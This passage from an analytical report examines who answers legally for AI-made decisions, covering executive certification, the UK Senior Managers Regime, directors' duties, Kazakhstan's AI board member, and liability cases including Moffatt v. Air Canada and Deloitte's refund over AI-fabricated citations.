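In June 2002, shortly before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of about 950 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. If investors thought the oath revealed something, share prices should have moved when executives signed or missed the deadline. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant reaction. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that shares in the 42 bank holding companies on the list rose by roughly half a per cent relative to the market. Banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to judge, which might explain the difference, but the sample is small and covers only one turbulent summer.

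Share prices can't show whether the accounts became more honest. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) compared companies' accounts from before and after the Act. Managers can inflate profit through the accounts, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or through the business, for example by cutting research just before the year ends. The first practice grew until 2002 and then declined, while the second increased. The Act covered nearly every listed company at once, so the study had no good comparison group, and publicity about Enron could have had the same effect. Even so, the result is consistent with managers avoiding false entries because they had to certify the accounts, and meeting their targets in ways they could certify truthfully.

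A better comparison is possible for section 404 because small companies could delay compliance. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares. Those that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously but paid much higher audit fees, and on balance the requirement reduced the market value of small companies.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies whose managers must assess internal controls but which are exempt from getting an auditor's opinion on them. They estimated that between 2007 and 2014 this exemption saved the companies $388 million in audit fees but cost them $719 million in earnings because control problems went unfixed. It also delayed a $935 million fall in market value that disclosing those problems would have caused. The figures depend on assumptions about how many companies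 hid or missed a problem, but they suggest that a manager's signature is worth considerably more when someone independent checks it.

Executives also have a reason not to find or admit problems. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) found that, among companies that later corrected accounting errors caused by weak controls, only about a third had disclosed the weakness while the accounts were wrong. In a follow-up with Biyu Wu (2015), they found that lawsuits and management departures were more common after a correction if the company had disclosed the weakness beforehand. An executive who has admitted a weakness can't later claim that she didn't know about it. The radiologists in Bernstein's experiments faced a similar problem, since being open about a disagreement with the AI gave the patient's lawyer something to use against them.

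### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in response to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission reported that top bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to nearly all regulated financial firms since the end of 2019.

A UK government (2015) policy paper lists its main features. A person needs a regulator's approval before she takes up a senior management function, such as chief executive, finance chief or head of compliance. Her firm must document what she is responsible for, in what is now called a statement of responsibilities. She must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches in that area. (The "certification" in the name is a separate requirement, under which firms themselves vouch each year for the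 fitness of less senior staff.)

The last of these features is the duty of responsibility. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if her firm broke a rule, she was responsible for the activity at the time, and she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the duty took effect. The regulators can fine her, censure her publicly or ban her from the industry. Unlike an American prosecutor, they don't have to show that she knew about the breach. A separate offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, but nobody appears to have been charged with it.

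Public penalties are rare, and several have concerned managers' own behaviour more than their oversight of others. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, head of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for failing to tell the regulator about a serious tax matter.

The case most relevant to AI began in April 2018, when TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. Many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and service did not return to normal until December. TSB had relied on a supplier to build and run the system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check the supplier's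 assurances that the system was ready. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much.

If a manager thought she had a one in 100 chance each year of a fine like Abarca's, her expected loss would be about £816 a year, which is hardly enough to justify spending a week questioning a supplier. Damage to her career probably matters more. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), nearly all the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour, though they were describing themselves to their own regulator.

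### What regulators said about AI in 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* criticised the regulators for waiting to see how AI developed. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The regulators had told the committee that firms did not need a new senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expected attention at many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology.

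The FCA agreed in March to share examples of good and poor practice. It had already asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI could change retail finance. His review appeared on 6 July, and according to FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), it predicts a shift from services led by people to services that AI carries out on their behalf. One in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. The review recommends that the FCA:

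1. secure and adapt the boundary of what it regulates;
2. strengthen coordination and oversight across the financial system;
3. monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its rules;
4. expand its AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator;
5. prepare for finance carried out by AI agents;
6. use AI agents in its own supervision;
7. develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage money.

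The third recommendation is the most relevant to senior managers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial* (2026), the review describes the existing framework as sound but under strain, because the human role changes as AI systems act more independently. It also describes the Senior Managers Regime as an important safeguard. But *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the meaning of "reasonable steps" for autonomous AI as an open question.

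The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out an aim, shared with regulators, of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability robust. The FCA (2026) introduced modest changes on 24 April in policy statement PS26/6. For example, a criminal records check for a new senior manager now stays valid for six months instead of three. A second phase may change which functions need approval, but it depends on legislation. A bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute was before the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). None of this abolishes the duty of responsibility, although fewer approved functions could leave fewer people subject to it.

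The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026). The same day, Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented its wider approach in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). *AI in financial services* contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The law firm also reports that the FCA is acting on six of Mills's recommendations and will build on existing projects instead of creating the money-management service.

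The FCA met the committee's deadline but only partly answered the question about senior managers. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's examples call for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas and to seek expertise where needed. The examples don't specify how much testing or evidence would be enough. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained a month later that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

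### Answering for a system instead of a decision

Sarbanes-Oxley requires two officers to certify the accounts and the controls behind them, and the Senior Managers Regime makes an executive accountable for how she runs her part of the business. Neither requires a person to approve individual decisions, so a bank could automate every loan decision and still comply with both. However, data protection law gives applicants separate rights over some automated decisions.

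Suppose a British bank's AI system decides 400,000 loan applications a year and wrongly refuses one applicant in 200. Paying someone £15 to check each decision would cost £6 million. The head of lending instead has staff re-examine 3,000 randomly chosen decisions a month, which costs £540,000 a year. She expects about 15 wrong refusals in each sample. If a faulty update raises the rate to one in 50, the next sample should contain about 60. This evidence and her authority to switch the system off give her substantive control over it, even though nobody signs off on individual loans.

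But if the system starts attributing strangers' debts to 20 applicants a month, the sample will contain about two of them on average, too few to stand out from the normal variation around 15. The baker would probably be among the other 18, and even if she complained, the head of lending could show that she had taken reasonable steps. Checking every file might have caught the mistake, if the officer spent more than thirty seconds on each one.

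A senior manager might still prefer to keep a loan officer on every decision. The bank would pay the £6 million, but she would have to pay a fine herself. A rule that a human approves every refusal is also easy to describe to a regulator. The signatures are valuable to her as personal protection, even if they do nothing for applicants.

The FCA seems aware of this. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA warns that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk and can create false comfort or become a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm that depends on people stepping in to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how the firm uses it. A manager who follows this advice may end up with fewer reviewers and a better system.

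Most firms have not gone that far. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey can't show whether the Senior Managers Regime is the reason. Firms might also be cautious because the technology is new or they don't trust it yet.

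### Managers who can't understand the model

HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some firms find it unduly burdensome for senior managers to answer for systems they don't fully understand. It also reports the FCA's reply that it is reasonable to expect managers to understand AI in their own area. According to Mondaq, the October publication clarified that managers need not be experts in every technical detail, but must understand enough to oversee the system and challenge how it is used.

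Managers have always been accountable for decisions whose reasoning they could not fully see. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that delegating to an agent whose aims may differ from one's own is not a new problem. A bank's chief executive can't follow everything a trader is thinking, so she limits his positions and watches his profits and losses. The head of lending can supervise an AI system in much the same way, because she will learn within a year or two which borrowers have stopped paying.

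The comparison is weaker for pension advice, where a mistake may not show for twenty years. A trader can also be questioned and has a career to lose. One of the regime's conduct rules requires senior managers to delegate only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee that person effectively, which shows that the drafters had people in mind.

A manager also has less control when another company supplies the model. In the October survey, 81 per cent of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for the most important systems they bought. That looks like TSB's position in 2018. The FCA suggests that firms negotiate a right to advance notice of changes to a vendor's model, according to Mondaq. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get that right from a large AI company. If its manager is fined after an unannounced update, she will be closer to a moral crumple zone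 than the head of lending, although she could still have decided not to use the product.

Large firms might find these demands easier to meet, but they have not asked for more detailed ones. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a summary of responses to an earlier consultation, reports that firms and others said existing governance, including this regime, was sufficient for AI. CMS reports that respondents to the Mills Review again wanted no AI-specific rules. General rules let a firm adapt its controls as the technology changes, but its managers must then learn what "reasonable" means from the first enforcement case.

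### The White House accord

The most prominent American commitment on oversight of advanced AI makes no named person liable. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, this resembles section 404, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and Trump himself called it "morally binding".

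Ordinary law could still apply to what signatories say about the accord. If a listed company such as Nvidia told investors that an auditor had approved its AI controls when none had, those investors could sue for securities fraud. But neither a regulator nor a court could penalise an executive just for breaking her promise to follow the accord.

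## Company boards: whether directors can hand decisions to AI

The bank's board of directors sits above the head of lending. Company law makes the board responsible for how the company is run, but it has always let directors delegate work, because they can't make every decision at a large bank themselves. A board that met for 40 hours a year and did nothing but review 400,000 loan applications would have about a third of a second for each one.

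Directors may delegate tasks, but they may not give up their office. A retailer's board would be delegating if it let an AI system set prices in its 900 shops, read a report on the results every quarter and could switch the system off. If the board instead bound itself to adopt whatever strategy the system recommended, the directors would have given up their office, even if they still met and signed the minutes.

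### Delegation in Delaware

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can delegate management as long as they direct it. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, which rules out an AI.

In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can't contract away their duty to use their own judgment, but that a business decision is not an abdication merely because it limits what the board can do later. DSC Communications had promised its chief executive, James Donald, a large payout if the board interfered unreasonably with his management, and Donald was to decide in good faith what was unreasonable. The court rejected a shareholder's argument that the directors had abdicated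 by making it so expensive to overrule him.

An AI system could constrain a board in much the same way. If the retailer dismisses its pricing staff, and rebuilding the department would cost $200 million, the directors will hesitate to switch the system off. After *Grimes*, a court would probably treat that as an ordinary business decision, provided the directors understood the commitment they were making. A contract that forbade them to switch the system off would be much easier to challenge in court.

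Peter Kahl, who has written on automated decisions and directors' duties, argues that directors may delegate operational functions but must stay responsible for the criteria by which the company frames and ranks its choices. On this view, software may set the price of milk, but the board must decide whether to prioritize this year's profit or customer loyalty. No court appears to have applied the abdication test to software yet.

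### Relying on an AI's advice

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on any "other person" whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's expertise. An AI is not an officer, an employee or a person, so a director who relies on a chatbot's advice about whether to buy a rival company will struggle to claim this protection.

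But the finance chief could put the same question to the same chatbot and present the answer as her own report, and the directors would then be relying on an officer. Section 141(e) therefore gives a company a reason to put a human between the chatbot and the board, but it does not clearly require the directors to ask how much of the report she wrote. However, Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the section does not protect blind reliance, and that directors who leave an important monitoring system entirely to others and never reconsider doing so may get little protection from it.

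Even without that protection, careless directors seldom have to pay. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement. The state legislature responded by allowing companies to exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains that this exemption covers negligent oversight but not bad faith. If the directors of such a company spent 20 minutes approving a takeover that an AI had recommended, its shareholders would probably recover nothing from them for carelessness.

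### The duty of oversight

Most automated decisions never reach the board, so a shareholder who objects to them usually has to claim that the directors failed in their oversight. The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations including illegal payments to doctors for referrals. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about such problems. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed that they are liable only for bad faith, which means they either utterly failed to set up a system or consciously failed to monitor the one they had.

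These claims are normally derivative, which means that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a rare success for the shareholders. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had given customers listeria, and three of them died. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. For a lender whose software decides every application, the software's accuracy might be just as critical.

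In the *McDonald's* litigation of 2023, a judge held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, but only within their own areas. He let a claim proceed against the company's former head of human resources, who allegedly ignored warnings of sexual harassment, but dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. The executive in charge of an automated hiring system would presumably owe the same duty for that system.

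### Two rulings on Boeing

Judge Morgan Zurn has ruled twice on whether Boeing's directors neglected safety. In 2021 she let shareholders go ahead with a lawsuit over two crashes of the 737 Max, which had killed 346 people. They alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had not regularly discussed it. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

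By January 2024, when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, Boeing's board had a safety committee, and an internal safety organisation reported to it. Shareholders sued again, claiming that the directors had ignored warnings about manufacturing and approved production targets that the company could not meet safely. On 13 August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court, dismissed the case without letting the shareholders amend their complaint.

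Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the judge treated the detailed safety reports to the board as a sign of good faith. She rejected the argument that the number of reports was itself a warning, agreeing with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The three are partners at the law firm that represented Boeing and its directors, so they have an interest in reading the ruling broadly. But Skadden, another law firm, gives a similar account and quotes the judge as writing that directors aren't liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized".

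The two outcomes differed largely because of committees and reports. A company that automates its decisions can therefore protect its directors by making a committee responsible for AI and sending it regular reports, even if no one reviews individual decisions. This arrangement may still do some good, since a committee that reads test results could notice a failing system.

AI can also keep bad news from the board. Matera points out that directors can't consciously disregard a warning that never appears. If software sorts a manufacturer's safety complaints and discards the serious ones, directors who didn't know are probably safe from liability. They are less safe if they have seen signs that the software is failing. Suppose it usually passes on 500 of 20,000 complaints a month, but only 100 after an update, while a regulator opens an inquiry into the product. The product may have become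 safer, but directors who knew about both the drop and the inquiry and asked no questions would struggle to defend themselves in court.

### Independent judgment in Britain and Australia

British law is stricter on paper. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgment, and section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. Ordinary negligence is enough for a breach, and a company can't exempt its directors from liability in advance, as a Delaware company can. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), which followed the bank's collapse under a rogue trader's hidden losses, the judge accepted that directors may delegate but held that they must keep supervising whoever does the work.

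Australia's Centro case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), concerned directors who had relied on other people to check the accounts. Centro, which owned shopping centres, had classified about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The finance staff, the outside auditor and the board all missed the error. The judge held that every director had to read the accounts, understand them and ask about anything that looked wrong. An AI-written summary would be a poor substitute for that. The penalties were light. The chief executive paid A$30,000 and the finance chief received a two-year ban, but the non-executive directors faced no penalty beyond the finding that they had broken the law.

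In a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, applied these duties to AI. He noted that an Australian director must be an individual aged at least 18. Directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", but an AI is none of these. Directors remain responsible for what a delegate does unless they reasonably believed that the delegate would act properly and was reliable and competent.

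It is unclear what happens if the delegate then hands the whole task to an AI. Bell asks whether the delegate must be competent at the task or at using AI, and whether the board has in substance improperly delegated to a machine. He leaves both questions open, partly because they might come before him as a judge. But he finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use Australia's business judgment rule. That rule protects a good-faith decision only if the director informed herself and had her own reasons for thinking it was in the company's interests.

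Some scholars think directors may soon risk liability for *not* consulting AI, since the law expects them to be properly informed. Bell accepts that AI may help directors show they were informed, but thinks requiring them to search everything available would be too prescriptive. He suggests that boards require managers to disclose where they used AI in a report, how they checked the output and whether they consider it reliable. Such a rule would remove the ambiguity about the finance chief's report, and might also have helped at Pinsent Masons, where the senior lawyers did not know that an AI had produced the text they approved.

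### "AI due care" in Europe

Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that the EU's AI Act affects company boards although it does not regulate them, because its requirements on documentation and human oversight change what a court can reasonably assume about how directors reached a decision. They call the resulting standard "AI due care". It involves knowing enough about a system to ask useful questions, anticipating its risks, and making sure that it treats people fairly and lawfully. They say this is an interpretation of the existing duty of care, not a new duty, so it binds directors only if judges adopt it.

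In their main example, an AI trained on past performance gradually moves a company's staff out of rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased. Months later a parliamentary inquiry finds a pattern of exclusion, and the directors can't work out how the system's parameters were set. In Delaware they would probably escape liability unless they had ignored a clear warning. German managers might not, because section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act makes them prove that they took proper care once the company shows that their conduct may have caused it a loss. But the company must have suffered a loss, and in this example its profits rose.

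Montagnani and Passador also worry that directors will respond with paperwork. A board could hold a training day, approve an AI policy and keep a risk register without questioning what the system does.

### Kazakhstan's AI board member

Most "AI directors" have had no vote. Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong investment firm put on its board in 2014, had only observer rights, according to Bell. But in October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a board member with voting rights. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that it can vote on strategic and financial matters.

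Samruk-Kazyna's appointment of an AI to its board appears to be unlawful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, under which only a natural person may be a director. The fund answered critics by citing its own statute, which lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov observes that this power doesn't determine who is eligible. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the financial regulator said in January 2026 that the natural-person rule was mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owned it. TASS took this from a letter that an association of minority shareholders had published. No court seems to have ruled on the appointment.

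SKAI stayed on the board regardless. In May the stock exchange, KASE, announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board had eight members. The August list on the fund's website, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, has eight names only if SKAI is counted. It calls SKAI a "member", while four of the seven humans have the title "independent director". Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the fund got a new head on 1 December as the president called for major reform, and it is unclear whether SKAI still has its seat.

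SKAI's vote has probably not changed any board decision so far. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that by early January SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items, or between 18 and 42 votes in total. It had voted in favour of nearly all of them, as had the other members. Boards often settle their disagreements before they vote, so this agreement is weak evidence about the quality of SKAI's analysis. But SKAI would cast the deciding vote if one of the seven humans were absent and the other six split evenly.

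Nobody has said publicly who would answer for that decision. SKAI has no legal personality, so a court can't fine it or order it to pay damages. Ospanov notes that people have to upload its documents and would have to sign its ballot in a postal vote, although Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions. The underlying model belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, so the government owns both the fund and the technology behind the board member described as independent. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to seek a written promise that they will be compensated if a decision SKAI voted on turns out to be invalid.

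### Should a company be able to run itself?

Some scholars think the law should prepare for companies without human directors. John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, expect that AI will one day be able to replace people even at the top of a company, beginning with "self-driving subsidiaries" that do very little. Company law would then need to focus less on directors who neglect shareholders and more on software that harms outsiders and on who sets the software's goals. Martin Petrin, in a chapter that Bell quotes, goes further and predicts that a single AI will eventually replace both the board and the management, and do the job better.

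Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche call this thinking the "tech nirvana fallacy", because it compares flawed human boards with perfect software that does not exist. Kahl's objection to handing over the company's criteria would hold even if the software were excellent. Montagnani and Passador similarly argue that judges have no good reason to defer to a decision that no human really made.

If a director's only job is to make good decisions, software that makes better ones is a reason to replace her. Accuracy isn't enough if someone must also choose the company's aims and be accountable for them. This argument for human directors is weaker in Delaware, where directors rarely have to pay for their decisions with their own money.

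The rule that directors must be human is also easier to avoid in a subsidiary. American companies often hold parts of their business in limited liability companies, which need no board. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that the operating agreement of such a company could require it to follow decisions made by software. Courts have not tested the idea. If it works, a bank could put its lending business into such a company, and the bank's directors would still owe only the duty of oversight.

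Company law therefore does much more to keep humans on the board than to keep them in the company's everyday decisions. A Delaware board that wants to automate hiring, pricing or lending should read regular reports, respond to clear warnings and keep the power to stop the system. British and Australian directors have to take more care, but their general duties don't require a person to approve each loan refusal either. Because directors owe these duties to the company, the baker whose loan the software wrongly refused could not sue them for a breach. The board is likely to consider losses like hers only if there are enough of them to bring a fine or a scandal.

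## Customers: what buyers get from an accountable human

The baker can't sue the bank's directors, but she can take her next loan application to another bank. If enough customers prefer a lender that keeps a loan officer, the bank has a commercial reason to employ one even where no law requires it. The strength of that reason depends on what customers want from the officer. The baker may want better decisions, a person who can explain a refusal and correct her record, or compensation when the bank gets it wrong. An officer can improve decisions if she catches what the software misses, and she can talk to customers. But the bank can pay compensation without her, as long as it has the money.

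A guarantee of compensation also changes who benefits from review. Suppose a company buys a market report written by AI. The report has a one in ten chance of containing an error that would cost the company $50,000, and an expert's review would halve that chance. Without a guarantee, the review is worth $2,500 to the company. If the supplier promises to cover the whole loss and the company can always prove an error, the company loses nothing, so the review is worth $2,500 to the supplier and nothing to the company. If the company could prove only 60 per cent of errors, the review would be worth $1,000 to the company and $1,500 to the supplier. A customer with a good guarantee therefore has little reason to ask who checked the work, unless an error could do harm that money can't repair.

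### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then claimed the reduction, and the airline refused.

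The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. In effect, the tribunal member wrote, Air Canada was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should have been C$10 higher. Moffatt had added up the two fares correctly, and the tribunal member "corrected" the sum.)

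The airline was therefore liable for a promise no employee had approved. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and the claim was for negligence, so an airline that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might win a similar case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

An employee who can apologise but can't authorise a refund is of limited use to a customer. Moffatt dealt with employees as well as the chatbot. One quoted the reduced fare over the telephone, and another admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". But the airline offered only a C$200 coupon, and Moffatt got the money only after 15 months and a tribunal ruling.

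The ruling also gives an airline little reason to have people approve a chatbot's answers. If the chatbot answers a million questions a year, and one answer in 10,000 leads to an award like Moffatt's, the awards would cost about C$81,000. Paying employees C$30 an hour to spend one minute on each answer would cost C$500,000. The airline would do better to pay the claims and fix the chatbot.

### Deloitte's partial refund

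In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and in August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that an academic had noticed. The report attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and credited Carolyn Adams with an article that does not seem to exist. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support advice about software design, but that article criticises strict conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

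Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. The employment department had agreed to let it use AI to analyse computer code. Shortly before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's Australian chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Neither letter makes clear how thoroughly anyone checked the citations.

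The Department of Finance's *MAS Head Agreement* (2023), a published version of the standard contract for government consultants, requires suppliers to use due skill and care and to correct their own errors. The refund, however, was based on the payment schedule. Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that the last instalment, A$97,587.11, was payable for a report that met professional quality standards. The department demanded it back, also citing Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid the money, about 22 per cent of the contract's original value. Deloitte also issued a corrected report, but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

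A refund of that size is a modest incentive to check citations. If checking every citation would have taken three days at A$2,000 a day, the risk of a refund would by itself justify the A$6,000 cost only if that risk was above about 6 per cent. The threat to future business was probably more serious. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported in December that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

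### New contract terms for consultants

Australia's Department of Finance now covers AI in its contract templates for consultants. Under *Schedule 6* (2025), the template for orders, an agency either bans AI or allows it for listed purposes. If the agency allows AI, the supplier remains "fully responsible" for the contract, must check that the AI's output is accurate and reliable, and must keep detailed records available to the agency on request. *Schedule 5* (2025), the template for inviting bids, includes the risks of a supplier's proposed AI use in the criteria for choosing a bidder.

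The Department of Finance introduced these terms after the errors came to light, but the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) had described very similar model clauses on 1 July, before Deloitte delivered its final report. The scandal may have led the government to adopt the terms sooner.

The connection is clearer in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid Deloitte Canada C$1.6 million for a health workforce report that also contained fake citations. According to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, the province changed its contract templates ten days after the newspaper broke the story. Suppliers must now declare every intended use of AI, and the province may refuse a use or audit it. The radio station CKOM reported that the province was still considering its options for compensation. Canada's federal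 procurement department also requires suppliers to identify any use of AI in advance, according to paNOW.

The Australian terms don't require a named person to check the AI's output, so a supplier might meet them by having a second AI system do it. Solicitors Journal warns financial firms that they can no longer treat a supplier's checks as an independent safeguard if the supplier uses AI both to do the work and to check it. The Australian order template has a space for the supplier's key staff and their qualifications, and the 2023 head agreement lets a supplier quote above its standard rates for experts. The government may therefore pay extra for particular people without requiring them to read what the AI produced.

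### What customers will pay for a reviewer

These terms suggest that governments want disclosure, checking and someone to hold responsible, but they don't show how much governments would pay for a human reviewer. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) comes closest by telling agencies that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. An agency that bans AI anyway is accepting that risk. However, the guide doesn't estimate the extra cost, and the agency might be worried about confidential data rather than the quality of the work.

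A client who pays a lawyer by the hour can see the price of review on the bill. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) allows lawyers to charge for the time they spend checking an AI's draft. But lawyers have a professional duty to check their filings, so the bill can't show whether the client would have paid for the checking if she could have refused it.

Opinion surveys are weak evidence too, since people can say they want a human involved without having to pay for one. Companies that sell human review also have a reason to exaggerate the demand for it. Experiments that ask people to name a price are somewhat better. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that people would pay less for health care from a computer than from a human. Their resistance disappeared when the computer only supported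 a human who made the decision. This suggests that patients might pay for a doctor's involvement without knowing how carefully she reviews the computer's advice. But the study predates ChatGPT, and people may feel differently now that many use AI every day.

Some customers have preferred the cheaper option. The builder in the television contest saved £960 by choosing Garfield over the trainee solicitor, though he was only one customer and the debt was small. A client with millions at stake might pay an extra £960 for a review that worked, but would have trouble finding out whether the firm had done one.

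### Bauer's model of a pledge to pay

AI can now cheaply produce a report that looks expert, so a polished report no longer shows that experts worked on it. Bauer argues that a supplier can still prove it has experts by pledging to pay if the work fails, because the pledge costs more for a supplier without experts.

Suppose a client would lose $100,000 if the work failed, and the supplier pledges to pay $180,000 if the client can prove a failure. The AI makes a serious mistake in one job in 20, the supplier's experts would catch four out of five of these, and the client can prove 60 per cent of the failures that reach it. A supplier with experts expects to pay out $1,080 per job, while one without them expects to pay out $5,400. If the experts cost $3,000 per job, a supplier that employs them expects to spend $4,080 in total, which is $1,320 less than one that falsely claims to employ them.

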